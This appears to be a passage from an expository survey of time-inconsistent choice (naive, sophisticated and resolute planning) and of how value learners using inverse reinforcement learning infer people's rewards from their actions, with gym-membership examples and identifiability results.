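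Because t appears in the formula, two resolute people with the same reward function can behave differently in the same situation. Suppose a friend gives someone a guest pass at the gym door. This person has no earlier plan, so they value exercising at −1 and go home. A member who made their plan one step earlier goes in and exercises.

Time can matter within a single plan as well. Suppose a person who discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 takes a bus to a bakery, where they can eat a roll worth 10 at once or wait one step for a fresh one worth 14. The bus takes either one step or three.

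| Bus journey | Roll at once | Fresh roll | Resolute plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10/2 = 5 | 14/3 ≈ 4.7 | Eat at once |
| 3 steps | 10/4 = 2.5 | 14/5 = 2.8 | Wait |

A naive or sophisticated person eats immediately in both cases, because at the counter the fresh roll is worth only 14/2 = 7. Skalse and Abate prove that in some tasks no policy that depends only on the current situation is resolute.

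Resolute people can respond to events as they happen, since their plan can cover what to do if the bus is late or the gym is closed, but how they weigh the rewards stays fixed. The model does not specify when a plan begins. A gym member might have made theirs when they joined, on New Year's Day or that morning, and someone who makes a new plan every morning behaves from one day to the next like a naive person.

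### McClennen and Machina

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He was concerned with risk, not delay. Lotito describes one of McClennen's examples, in which a person prefers a certain $2,400 to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, but also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400.

This person can enter a draw that gives them a 34% chance of reaching a choice between the certain $2,400 and the gamble on $2,500, and otherwise pays nothing. Alternatively, they can take a ticket that has a 34% chance of paying $2,401 and otherwise pays $1. They would most like to enter the draw and then gamble, since that gives them a 33% chance of $2,500 overall. But if they reach the choice, they will prefer the certain $2,400.

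A naive person enters the draw, changes their mind and takes the $2,400, though the ticket would have paid them $1 more whatever happened. A sophisticated person foresees the change of mind and takes the ticket. A resolute person enters the draw and gambles, and gets the prospect they liked best at the start. McClennen concluded that resolute choice is the only one of the three that does not leave people worse off by their own preferences.

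Resolute choice violates a principle that McClennen called separability, which requires people to choose at each point as if they were facing the remaining options for the first time. The guest and the member at the gym door have the same options and the same reward function, so under separability they would have to do the same thing.

A year earlier, the economist Mark Machina had similarly argued in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) that a risk someone has run and escaped can still matter to them. On this view, a person who reaches the choice in McClennen's draw still takes into account the 66% chance they ran of getting nothing. They therefore still compare a 33% chance of $2,500 with a 34% chance of $2,400, and still prefer to gamble.

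Lotito treats the two theories as substantially equivalent because they lead to the same choices, but they differ on whether the person experiences a conflict. McClennen's resolute person does something they would rather not do, while Machina's does what they prefer, given what they have been through. Machina's reasoning also does not extend to the gym, because it depends on risks the person has already run, and the member has run none by the time they reach the door.

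### Binding, willpower and the absence of conflict

A resolute person who planned to exercise would rather go home on reaching the gym, is free to do so, and exercises anyway. Other people can carry out the same plan without being resolute. Some are bound from outside, like the member whose gym charges a penalty for turning back. Others have no conflict, because the benefit of exercise is large enough that even a naive person would go in.

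Hey and Panaccione, two economists who have classified people in experiments as naive, sophisticated or resolute, illustrate the resolute type with Ulysses tied to the mast. He is a better example of a sophisticated person using a commitment device. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Ulysses expected to try to free himself when he heard the Sirens, so he told his companions to tie him up and resist his attempts. The ropes kept him to his plan, whereas a resolute Ulysses would have listened to the Sirens untied and sailed on by his own will.

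The economists Bénabou and Tirole (2004) make the same distinction in *Willpower and Personal Rules*. In the working-paper version, they list tying oneself to the mast among external commitments, along with avoiding temptation and holding savings that are hard to spend. They contrast these with internal commitments such as diets, exercise regimens and resolutions.

### How people might keep a resolution

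The formal model assumes that people can keep their plans, but does not explain how. The psychiatrist George Ainslie argued in *Breakdown of Will* (2001) that willpower consists largely of personal rules, which work because people treat each choice as a precedent. Someone who skips the gym today takes this as a sign that they will skip it next time too, so they are in effect choosing between a habit of going and a habit of staying at home.

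Suppose the gym member's next visit comes three steps after today's. At the door, exercising today is worth −1, and exercising at the next visit is worth −16/4 + 30/5 = +2. If skipping today means skipping next time as well, exercising today is worth −1 + 2 = +1, and the member goes in. They would prefer to skip today and start next time, which is worth +2. The rule therefore holds only while they believe that skipping today means skipping next time, and a good excuse for treating today as an exception is enough to break it.

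Bénabou and Tirole's model explains why one lapse should make another more likely. People do not remember their past motives and feelings perfectly, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse makes them think their willpower is weaker, so they see less point in restraining themselves in future. For example, suppose that if a member skips exercise today, there is a probability p that they will remember the lapse and skip the next visit as a result. Exercising today is then worth −1 + 2p, which is positive only if p is above 1/2. A member who easily forgets or explains away their lapses won't keep the rule.

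In this model, self-control increases with self-confidence and decreases with earlier external constraints. Someone whose trainer always made them go to the gym cannot take their attendance as proof of willpower. Bénabou and Tirole also find that people may adopt far too rigid rules that lead to compulsive behaviour such as miserliness, workaholism or anorexia. A value learner could mistake a rule like this for a strong desire for money or work.

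If Ainslie or Bénabou and Tirole are right, people who keep a resolution to exercise are acting on their present preferences, because they prefer to exercise once they count the effect on later visits. Strictly speaking, they are then sophisticated people whose choices today affect their choices tomorrow, and the resolute model is a convenient approximation of what they do. It should work well for long-running habits but badly for one-off plans, where a lapse has no later choices to affect.

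Philosophers have suggested another mechanism, which could also work for a single occasion. In *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), Richard Holton describes resolutions as intentions that people form to withstand temptations they expect. People keep a resolution mostly by not reopening the question. A member who does this goes into the gym and gets changed without comparing −1 with 0 at the door.

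Holton argues that this can be rational, because temptation distorts people's judgement. A decision made calmly in advance is often better than one made at the door, so a person may do well to make a habit of not reconsidering, except when they get important news such as an injury. The philosopher Michael Bratman similarly thinks people have a reason to stick to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it.

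### Is it rational to act against a present preference?

Some critics regard resolute choice as impossible. Many economists define a preference by what a person chooses, so by that definition somebody who exercises must have preferred to exercise. The dispute is partly about words, because when defenders of resolute choice say that the member prefers to go home, they mean that the member would go home if deciding afresh.

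The philosopher Gregory Kavka posed a harder problem in 1983. A billionaire offers to pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. You will be paid before the time comes to drink, and you can keep the money whether or not you drink. By then you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this now, it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to.

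Other critics accept that people can keep such plans, but think doing so is irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from Derek Parfit in which a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. It is rational for him to take the drug, even though what he then does is irrational. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Rationality and Preference*, Parfit argued that it is not always rational to act on a disposition that was rational to acquire. Similarly, it might be beneficial to be resolute but still a mistake to exercise at the door.

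*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) defends resolute choice with a story about two farmers. One farmer's crops ripen first, and the neighbour will help harvest them only if the farmer sincerely promises to help in return. But the farmer is about to move to Florida, so once the first harvest is in, returning the help will take work and bring no benefit. A farmer who at each moment does whatever is best from then on cannot make the promise sincerely, and has to harvest alone. A farmer who keeps such promises gets the help, returns it, and is still better off than if they had harvested alone.

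Gauthier concludes that people should judge a way of making decisions by how well their lives go when they use it, including the opportunities it opens up, rather than judge each action separately. He therefore thinks it rational to drink the toxin. He points out that most people would consider it rational to spend an uncomfortable night strapped to a couch, with a tube set to deliver the toxin in the morning, if that were the only way to get the million. Making up your mind to drink it gets you the same money without the bad night. Critics can reply that this shows only that it is rational to make up your mind, if you can, not that it is rational to drink.

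Gauthier once argued that people should carry out any commitment that had been reasonable to make. By 1994 he thought they should do so only if they would end up better off than if they had never made it. Suppose a farmer would get 5 by harvesting alone. If the farmers help each other, this farmer has an 80% chance of getting 8 and a 20% chance of getting 0. Promising to help is worth 6.4 on average, so the promise looks worth making, but on Gauthier's later view a farmer who turns out to be unlucky has no reason to keep it.

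Gauthier's argument does not fit the gym well. The farmer and the toxin drinker benefit from having an intention, and carrying it out only makes them worse off, whereas the gym member benefits only from exercising. Gauthier also assumes that people always have the same aim, which is for their life to go as well as possible. If that means giving equal weight to every moment, exercising is worth −16 + 30 = +14 at the door, and the member doesn't need a resolution. If it means discounting by delay, the result of Gauthier's test depends on when the member applies it, because joining and exercising is better than never joining by their preferences at the start but worse by those at the door.

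McClennen defends resolute choice on the grounds that resolute people do better from the point of view of both their earlier and later selves. Lotito explains in *Resolute Choice in interaction* that McClennen expected people to be resolute when abandoning the plan would leave both selves worse off. A single gym visit does not meet this condition. The table compares the options, including a trainer who charges an extra 1 at the door and makes sure the member exercises.

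| Plan | Value at the start | Value at the door |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join and exercise by willpower | +1 | −1 |
| Join and exercise with the trainer | +0.5 | −2 |

For the person at the door, exercising is worse than staying out, so keeping to the plan is a sacrifice. McClennen's defence does work if the person would otherwise have hired the trainer, because willpower is then better for both selves. It also works if a whole habit is at stake, as in Ainslie's account, because exercising is then worth +1 even at the door.

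Gauthier later moved in a similar direction. Hurley explains in *Rational Deliberation* that Gauthier came to think rational people should aim for outcomes that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off. Applied to a person's successive selves, this rules out joining and then going home, since staying out is better at the start and no worse at the door. But it does not determine whether to stay out or to exercise by willpower.

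Bratman's defence fits the gym case best. He asks how the person will see things when the plan is over. If every step counts equally, joining and exercising comes to −1 − 16 + 30 = +13, while joining and going home comes to −1, so someone who goes home can expect to regret it. Someone who drinks the toxin gets only a day's illness from it, and Bratman, unlike Gauthier, does not think they should drink. His test relies on trusting the person's later view over their view at the gym door, though he accepts that regret is sometimes misguided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has more recently suggested that reason may require people to change their present preferences to fit the plan, in which case they would exercise without any conflict.

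Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that resolutions are so important. In their example, someone takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web. One more second of browsing will never determine whether the memo gets finished. The person has to stop in time to finish it, but does not need to have planned when. Similarly, no single visit to the gym is essential to getting fit, and a person may go often enough without ever having made a plan. A value learner therefore cannot take regular attendance as proof that somebody is keeping a resolution.

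## What goals each model infers from the same actions

A value learner observes only a person's actions, so in the gym example it has to infer the rewards from them. Suppose it is given Skalse and Abate's rewards for the fee (−1) and the effort of exercising (−16), but not for the benefit, y. The person again discounts hyperbolically with k = 1 and, for now, makes no random errors.

### Two thresholds

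At the start, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + y/3, which is positive if y is above 27. At the door, exercising is worth −16 + y/2, which is positive if y is above 32.

A naive person joins if y is above 27 and exercises if it is above 32. A sophisticated person joins only if they will go through with it, so they do both if y is above 32 and neither if it is below. A resolute person does both if y is above 27. The table shows what a learner can conclude under each of these assumptions, and under the assumption of no discounting, where the plan is worthwhile whenever y is above 1 + 16 = 17.

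| Assumption | Stays home | Joins, then goes home | Joins and exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | y below 27 | y between 27 and 32 | y above 32 |
| Sophisticated | y below 32 | Random error | y above 32 |
| Resolute | y below 27 | Random error | y above 27 |
| No discounting | y below 17 | Random error | y above 17 |

A sophisticated person who stays at home may still want to exercise. With a benefit of 30, they would like to join and go, but they know that they would turn back. If the gym fined members 2.5 for turning back, everybody with a benefit between 27 and 32 would join and exercise. A learner that assumed naivety would have no reason to suggest such a contract, because it would infer that the plan didn't appeal to this person even in advance. A learner that assumed no discounting would make a larger mistake, inferring that the benefit is smaller than the fee and effort combined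 when it could be almost twice that sum.

When someone joins a gym and exercises, the naive and sophisticated models imply that they still wanted to exercise when they arrived. The resolute model implies only that they wanted to when they made the plan. A resolute member with a benefit of 30 would rather have gone home on arrival, but an observer couldn't tell this from their attendance.

The models disagree most about a member who joins and then goes home. If this person is naive, the benefit lies between 27 and 32, so the full plan is worth between 10 and 15 when every step counts equally. A learner that assumes naivety therefore infers from the dropped plan that the member values exercise quite highly. Under any of the other assumptions, the learner must treat at least one of the two actions as a mistake, and if it attributes that mistake to random error, it has little reason to think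 the benefit is large.

Choice noise makes it possible to compare these conclusions. Suppose that α = 3, and that before seeing anything the learner considers every benefit from 0 to 60 equally likely. It then puts the probability that the benefit outweighs the fee and effort (y above 17) at 72%. After it sees the person join and go home, this probability is:

- 87% if it assumes that the person is naive
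- 59% if it assumes that they are sophisticated
- 34% if it assumes that they are resolute
- 1% if it assumes no discounting

So the learner that assumes naivety has good reason to help this member get to the gym, while the one that assumes no discounting should cancel the membership.

### How the thresholds depend on discounting and beliefs

These thresholds hold only for k = 1. In general, joining looks worthwhile if y is above (1 + 2k)(1 + 16/(1 + k)), and exercising looks worthwhile at the door if y is above 16(1 + k). At k = 2 the thresholds are about 32 and 48, so a naive person's dropped plan implies a much larger benefit than at k = 1. Below about k = 0.4, no benefit would lead the person to join and then go home, and all three models give the same answer. A learner that doesn't know k therefore can't tell a mildly impatient person with a moderate benefit from a very impatient person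 with a large one.

The inferred range also depends on the form of the discount function. With quasi-hyperbolic discounting, β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the threshold at the door is still 32, but joining looks worthwhile at any benefit above 18. If a naive person drops the plan, y is then between 18 and 32, a range nearly three times as wide as the previous one.

Economists who estimate preferences from sequences of choices also have to consider what people believe about themselves. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the value a person puts on an action depends on how they think their later selves will behave. If the quasi-hyperbolic gym member believes their future β will be β̂, they expect to exercise only if y is above 16/β̂. With β̂ = 0.8 this threshold is 20, so a dropped plan implies that y is between 20 and 32. With β̂ = 0.6 the range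 narrows to about 27 to 32, and with β̂ = 0.5 the person is sophisticated and never drops the plan.

### Inferring the type along with the goal

A designer who is unsure which model fits can let the learner infer the person's type as well. Suppose the learner starts by giving the naive, sophisticated and resolute models a probability of one third each, again with k = 1, every benefit from 0 to 60 equally likely and no random errors. A naive person stays at home if the benefit is below 27, and a sophisticated person if it is below 32. Staying at home therefore favours sophistication over naivety by 32 to 27. The other figures are calculated the same way.

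| Observation | Naive | Sophisticated | Resolute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays home | 31% | 37% | 31% |
| Joins, then goes home | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Joins and exercises | 31% | 31% | 37% |

A dropped plan tells the learner that the person is naive, while the other two observations hardly change the probability of each type. But the learner will rarely see a dropped plan, because only a naive person with a benefit between 27 and 32 drops one. Under the learner's assumptions, this happens in 5 of 180 cases, or just under 3%.

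A dropped plan is also much weaker evidence of naivety when people make random errors, because a person of any type may then join or turn back by mistake. At α = 3 it raises the probability that the person is naive from 33% to only 66%, and at α = 1 to only 41%.

A learner that is unsure which type a person is will also be unsure about the person's goal. At α = 3, a learner that started with equal probabilities for the three models would raise its probability that the benefit outweighs the fee and effort only from 72% to 74% after a dropped plan. The naive model's interpretation raises the probability, and the other two lower it by almost as much.

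### The restaurant grid

Evans and colleagues introduced this approach of inferring a person's type and goals together. In their example, people walk through a grid of streets to find somewhere to eat. Alice, the walker from the section on the naive model, heads for the vegetarian cafe but gives in to temptation at the donut shop on the way. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Without that route, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop or, if she valued the cafe enough, walk past the donuts knowing she could resist them.

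Each restaurant has one reward on arrival and another a step later, which is how the donuts can be tempting without being the better meal. A walker who is d steps away from a reward in their own planning values an action a in situation s as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[ EU(s′, a′, d + 1) ]

U is the undiscounted reward, s′ is the next situation and a′ is what the walker expects to do there. The two programs differ only in the delay they use to predict a′, which is d + 1 in the naive program and 0 in the sophisticated one.

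The learner tests combinations of five unknowns: the rewards, the walker's beliefs about which restaurants are open, the discount parameter k, the choice noise α, and the walker's type (naive, sophisticated or free of discounting). It calculates how likely the observed route would be under each combination and weights the combinations accordingly. Evans and colleagues used a coarse grid of values so that a computer could try every combination.

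Beth's detour makes most sense if she valued the cafe moderately relative to her k. If she valued it very little, she would have gone to the donut shop, whatever her k. If she valued it very highly compared with her k, she could have taken the short route without giving in. Similarly, the gym member's dropped plan makes sense only if their benefit matches their k.

Beth's beliefs could also explain her detour. Suppose it also leads towards a noodle shop, which is closed. If she thought the shop was open, she may have been going there and settled for the cafe. The learner then has to conclude that she likes noodles a lot. If she knew it was closed, her route is no evidence of whether she likes noodles.

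The learner's conclusions can also contradict a simple count of choices. Evans and colleagues gave it three trips by one person, who ate at the donut shop twice and took Beth's detour to the cafe once. It inferred a 0.59 probability that this person preferred the cafe. The figure rises if the learner's prior makes very noisy choices less likely. A learner that doesn't model time inconsistency infers that the person prefers donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise.

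### Comparing the learner with people

Evans and colleagues tested the learner by asking people to interpret the same routes. In the first experiment, 120 people in two groups used a scale of 1 to 3 to rate four explanations of either Alice's route or Beth's. Alice's group favoured the explanation that she gave in to temptation, while Beth's group favoured the explanation that she avoided it. But both groups knew about the walker's earlier trips to the cafe, so they only had to explain an exception to a known preference, which is easier than working out the preference.

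In the second experiment, people knew nothing about the walker and wrote their own explanations. Both the 31 people who saw Alice's route and the 40 who saw Beth's wrote more often about false beliefs or ordinary preferences than about temptation. The learner ranked the same three kinds of explanation highest. This is an undemanding test, because the researchers sorted the answers into only four categories, one of which was "other".

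Evans and colleagues say temptation scored low because only a narrow range of rewards would make it produce these routes. The same is true in the gym example, where the naive model predicts a dropped plan only if the benefit lies between 27 and 32, which has a probability of 8%. Any other explanation that was equally plausible to begin with, such as finding the gym too crowded, will end up more probable than the naive model if it predicts a dropped plan more than 8% of the time.

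In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips and said whether the person preferred the cafe or the donut shop. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the cafe, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 7 percentage points, and compare this with the learner's 0.59. But 54% of 50 people is 27, only two more than half. For a sample this size, 7 points is about one standard error, and the 95% margin is about 14. The result does suggest that people don't simply count choices, since most would then have said donuts. It is not good evidence that they make inferences the way the learner does, because random guessing would give a similar split.

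A more basic limitation is that the experiments compared the learner's inferences with human intuition rather than with preferences known to be correct. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and say a better standard is a priority for later work. If people are often wrong about why they drop their own plans, as Heidhues and colleagues argue, they may make the same mistakes about a stranger, and a learner that agreed with them would share those mistakes.

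The learner also has no resolute type. A resolute walker with Alice's preferences would take the short route, pass the donut shop and eat at the cafe. Unless the learner attributed this to random error, it would have to infer that the walker discounts very little or not at all, or values the cafe more than they do. It would then wrongly predict that the same person would walk past a donut shop when deciding on the spot.

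### Two systems in the same moment

The three models divide a person into selves at different times. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* (Peysakhovich, 2019) instead divides the person at each moment into a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. The systems can have different rewards and discount rates. System 2 chooses the action, but overriding system 1 takes effort, and the parameter ψ sets how much.

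In Peysakhovich's example, a dieter chooses between a donut and a kale smoothie. System 1 values the donut at 1 and the kale at 0, while system 2 values the donut at −1 and the kale at 1. For system 2, choosing kale now is worth 1 − ψ, where ψ is the effort of resisting the donut now, and choosing the donut is worth −1. The dieter therefore chooses kale if ψ is below 2. When they choose today what to eat tomorrow, the donut is less tempting because system 1 discounts more steeply. With discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, they choose kale if ψ is below 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. Someone with ψ between 2 and 3.3 therefore eats a donut today but will commit to kale for tomorrow.

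Peysakhovich also distinguishes naive from sophisticated planning, but applies the terms to what system 1 expects. A naive system 1 expects that system 2 will not overrule it later, so it resists every step that leads away from the donut. A sophisticated system 1 correctly predicts when system 2 will overrule it, so it does not resist earlier steps away from a donut it would not get anyway. In a simulated grid, the person with a naive system 1 keeps well away from the donut, while the person with a sophisticated one passes a single step from it.

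The simulation then compared what different learners would each infer from 50 simulated routes and the true discount rates. A standard IRL learner inferred that the person liked donuts, because routes that began next to the donut ended there. An assistant relying on this learner would offer donuts to someone whose system 2 would rather have nothing. Learners with the correct dual-system model inferred that only system 1 liked donuts.

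A learner that assumed a sophisticated system 1 still ranked the rewards correctly when the person's system 1 was naive, but a learner that assumed a naive system 1 when the person's was sophisticated made the same kind of error as standard IRL. This result comes from one grid and one set of parameters. It does not carry over to the naive and sophisticated people in the gym example, where those words mean something else.

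Dual-system planning also gives a different interpretation of the gym member's actions. Suppose that system 1 cares only about the present step, system 2 doesn't discount, both feel the fee and the effort equally, and ψ = 1. At the door, exercising requires 16 in effort and another 16 in self-control, so the person exercises if y is above 32. They know this when they decide whether to join. They also join above 32 if system 1 is sophisticated, but only above 34 if it is naive, because paying the fee then takes self-control too. They don't join and then go home in either case, so a dropped plan would again have to be a random error.

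If system 2's rewards are the true ones, there is a single standard for what is good for the person, which Peysakhovich sees as an advantage. A learner that models the person as successive selves has to decide whether to serve the self who joins or the self at the door. But the dual-system learner avoids this decision only because its designer has already made it, by treating system 2's rewards as the true ones.

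### Standard IRL on biased demonstrators

In a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Investigating Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Human Behavior*, Zatezalo (2023) measured how much worse a standard algorithm performs when it ignores time inconsistency. Zatezalo simulated demonstrators in a grid of 36 squares with a small, a medium and a big reward. A learner using maximum entropy IRL, which assumes approximately optimal choices, then inferred the rewards from their routes. Zatezalo used these rewards to generate new routes and compared them with routes generated from what the algorithm had learned from an unbiased demonstrator.

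The similarity was 43% for a sophisticated demonstrator with k = 0.02 and 31% with k = 0.2. For a naive demonstrator it was 39% with k = 0.02 and 25% with k = 0.1. Zatezalo concludes that the algorithm learns better from sophisticated people than from naive ones. This makes some sense, because naive people change their minds along the route in ways that a standard learner cannot explain.

The evidence for this is weak, however. Exponential discounters, who never reverse a plan, scored 45% with a discount factor of 0.9 but only 21% with factors of 0.7 and 0.8, which is lower than any figure for the naive demonstrators. Steep discounting alone can therefore lower the score as much as inconsistency does. The measure also compares routes rather than rewards, and counts two points as close if they are within about 2.3 squares of each other. Zatezalo acknowledges that the naive and sophisticated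 demonstrators may not behave exactly as the theory requires, because there was no time to adapt Evans and colleagues' programs fully.

### Recent work

Research from 2026 still infers goals and planning flaws together, but with flaws other than naivety or sophistication. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) study language models playing three games about shared resources. Their learner infers how heavily each language model weights its own payoff, the other player's payoff, inequality and the environment. It also infers a discount factor, a level of choice noise and the probability ω that the language model looks only one step ahead.

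This method has an advantage over the restaurant experiments because the researchers chose the goals, so they could check whether the learner recovered them. They instructed the language models to adopt 24 different sets of priorities, and the learner broadly recovered these, with some divergences that depended on the game and the language model. Models of behaviour fitted in one game also helped to predict choices in the others, whereas preferences measured with standard economic questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently help. Language models following instructions may, however, depart from their goals in different ways from people.

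Occasional short-sightedness could also explain why the gym member turns back. Somebody who looks ahead when joining, but only one step ahead at the door, sees the effort and not the benefit, and goes home. Without discounting or other noise, this happens with probability ω(1 − ω), at most 25%, whenever the benefit is above 17. Under Abels and colleagues' model, a dropped plan would therefore be evidence that the person values exercise, as it is under the naive model, but it would put no upper limit on how much.

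Kim and colleagues studied real people, 52 crossing a simulated road and 47 overtaking in a driving game. Two measures derived from their estimates of how far ahead people looked correlated with self-reported anxiety and motor impulsivity. This suggests that the estimates describe something about the person beyond the moves the researchers used to fit them. The correlations do not show whether the inferred rewards are correct, which is what matters for a value learner.

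The models in this section also assume that people already know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that earlier work, including Evans and colleagues', treats a person's way of choosing as fixed, although people often learn what they like by trying things. It proves that if a learner assumes only that a person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, it can work out which action is best for them but not how much better it is than the others. If a new gym member stops going after a few visits, such a learner would eventually conclude that staying at home is best for them. That is correct if the member has discovered that they dislike exercise, but if they are naive and still mean to go next week, the learner's assumption is false and it wrongly treats their repeated failure to go as evidence that they have learned what they like.

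## Whether actions alone can show which model is right

In the last section's gym examples, the learner knew how much the fee and the effort of exercising mattered to the person, and had to infer only the benefit. A real value learner usually knows none of the three. Economists call something identifiable if enough data would determine it. Without outside knowledge of the rewards, neither the rewards nor the model is identifiable from a person's choices in a single task.

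### Four explanations of the same choices

Suppose a learner watches one person face the gym decision thousands of times. The person joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. The table gives rewards under which each model produces exactly these percentages. Every row uses choice noise α = 1, and every row except the last uses hyperbolic discounting with k = 1.

| Model | Joining | Exercising | Benefit |
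|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1 | −16 | 30 |
| Sophisticated | +1 | −16 | 30 |
| Resolute | +1 | −16 | 21 |
| No discounting | +1 | −16 | 15 |

The naive person pays a fee because they hope to exercise. The other three like being members and join without intending to go. In the last section, a dropped plan was evidence of naivety only because the learner knew that joining was a cost.

A method from one of Skalse and Abate's proofs can build such explanations for any task that must end within a fixed number of steps. It starts at the last decision and chooses rewards that produce the observed percentages there. It then works backward one decision at a time. The later rewards are already set at each step, so it adds whatever immediate reward is needed to match the observed percentages. This works for both the naive and the sophisticated model, with any discount function.

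Actions alone can sometimes distinguish the resolute model from the other two, because a resolute person may choose differently in the same situation depending on how long ago they made their plan. Neither the naive nor the sophisticated model can fit choices that vary in this way, unless the learner has left something important out of its description of the situation.

### What stays unknown when the learner knows the model

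Skalse and Abate study an easier problem. They assume the learner is given the right model, the discount function, the level of choice noise, the consequences of each action and unlimited data. They ask which reward functions would still fit the data.

Under the Boltzmann rule, choices depend only on the differences in value between the available actions. Adding the same number to the value of every action in a situation therefore changes nothing. Skalse and Abate's Theorem 6 states that, in a task that must end within a fixed number of steps, two reward functions produce the same sophisticated behaviour exactly when

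Q₂^S(s, a) = Q₁^S(s, a) − Φ(s)

Here Q₁^S and Q₂^S are the sophisticated values under the two reward functions, and Φ is any function that assigns one number to each situation. The same result holds for naive behaviour (Theorem 7), with Q^N in place of Q^S. Every choice of Φ corresponds to some reward function, so infinitely many reward functions always fit.

Skalse and Abate give no such description for resolute behaviour. A resolute person's values depend on time, so the number could differ at each step, but the reward function cannot change with time. Some choices of Φ therefore correspond to no reward function, and Skalse and Abate do not determine which ones.

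This ambiguity matters because the reward functions that fit don't all recommend the same plan. In the gym example with k = 1, we can add any number x to the reward for joining and subtract 2x from both rewards available at the door. Seen from the start, a loss of 2x one step away is discounted to x, so the changes cancel. The table shows the result for x = 20.

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
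| Reward for joining | −1 | +19 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −56 |
| Reward for going home from the door | 0 | −40 |
| Benefit of exercise | 30 | 30 |
| Joining and exercising, valued at the start | +1 | +1 |
| Joining and going home, valued at the start | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage of exercising over going home, at the door | −1 | −1 |
| Joining and exercising, with every step counted equally | +13 | −7 |

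A and B behave identically whether both are naive, both are sophisticated or both are resolute. But when every step counts equally, A should join and exercise, while B should stay at home because B enjoys signing up but hates everything that happens at the gym, including walking out.

Theorem 9 shows that this problem affects nearly every task that must end within a fixed number of steps. The task need only include a point where the person's choice affects the chance of reaching some situation other than the end. Let d₁ be the person's discount function and d₂ another one. If d₁(1)/d₁(0) differs from d₂(1)/d₂(0), then for every reward function there is a second one that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but different behaviour under d₂. If d₁(1)/d₁(0) differs from γ, there is also a second one that produces the same behaviour under d₁ but has a different best plan under exponential discounting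 at rate γ. The undiscounted case is γ = 1, so if a person gives a reward one step away less weight than an immediate one, their behaviour does not identify their best undiscounted plan.

Theorem 9 does not apply to two discount functions that agree at one step and differ later. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and quasi-hyperbolic discounting with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 both give a reward one step away a weight of 1/2, but at two steps the weights are 1/3 and 1/2 respectively. Theorem 8 covers such pairs, but its guarantee is weaker. If the two functions differ at any delay that could occur with the given number of situations, the problem arises in at least one task, but not necessarily in the one the learner is watching.

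These results do not depend on time inconsistency. The actions of an exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 also fail to identify the plan that would be best for them without discounting. But a learner can still work out which plan is best under the person's own discounting, because that plan stays the same at every step. Someone with inconsistent preferences has no single plan that is best at every step, so a designer is more likely to want to evaluate the rewards with a different discount function, which is the case the theorems cover.

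Despite the theorems, a learner can still predict what the person will do in the same task, because every reward function that fits makes the same predictions. The theorems also show that a rival reward function exists, but it may be implausible. B's rewards, for example, fit only if going home from the gym is worth −40. A learner that knew it was worth 0 could rule out B and every other nonzero value of x.

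### Estimating present bias from a series of choices

Economists have studied the same problem using dynamic discrete choice models, in which people repeatedly choose among a few options with some randomness. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* proves that once the reward for one option is set to zero, exactly one set of rewards fits the observed choices for any given β and δ. A patient person and a very present-biased person with different rewards can therefore produce the same data.

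To narrow this down, economists add exclusion restrictions, which are assumptions that something changes a person's future prospects but not their current reward. In the paper's margarine example, a rival brand's price this week may affect what a household expects to buy later, but not what it gets from the brand it buys today. If that price changes the household's odds of buying today's brand rather than no margarine, the household must be responding to its expectations, and the size of the change shows how much weight it gives the future.

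With two such restrictions, only a finite number of pairs of β and δ fit, apart from some special cases. In the paper's simplest example, which has three periods, only one pair fits. Choices in the second period reveal the product βδ, the weight on the third period. Choices in the first period then separate β from δ. Two periods are never enough, because with only two, β and δ appear only as a product.

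Even so, the paper finds that realistic amounts of data give a precise estimate of βδ but poor separate estimates of β and δ, which play almost interchangeable roles in the equations. This matters for a value learner because β, not βδ, determines whether the person will change their mind.

The paper also assumes that people are sophisticated, and notes that its approach does not readily extend to naive or partially naive people. Its method can therefore measure present bias in someone already known to be sophisticated, but does not test whether they are. Fang and Wang published a proof for partially naive people in 2015, but Abbring and Daljord later found it incorrect and incomplete. According to the paper, Mahajan and colleagues succeeded for partially naive people in a three-period model with particular restrictions.

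### When someone does a task once

A simpler kind of data is the date someone completes a task with a deadline. In *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, Heidhues and Strack (2021) consider a person who decides each day whether to do the task or wait. In their model, the analyst cannot observe the costs and benefits, but knows that each day's net benefit is drawn independently from the same distribution.

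"Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices" proves that, among people who have not yet done the task, the share who do it rises as the deadline approaches, whatever their present bias. It also proves that if the observed shares never fall, then for any β and δ some distribution of net benefits explains them, whether people are sophisticated or fully naive.

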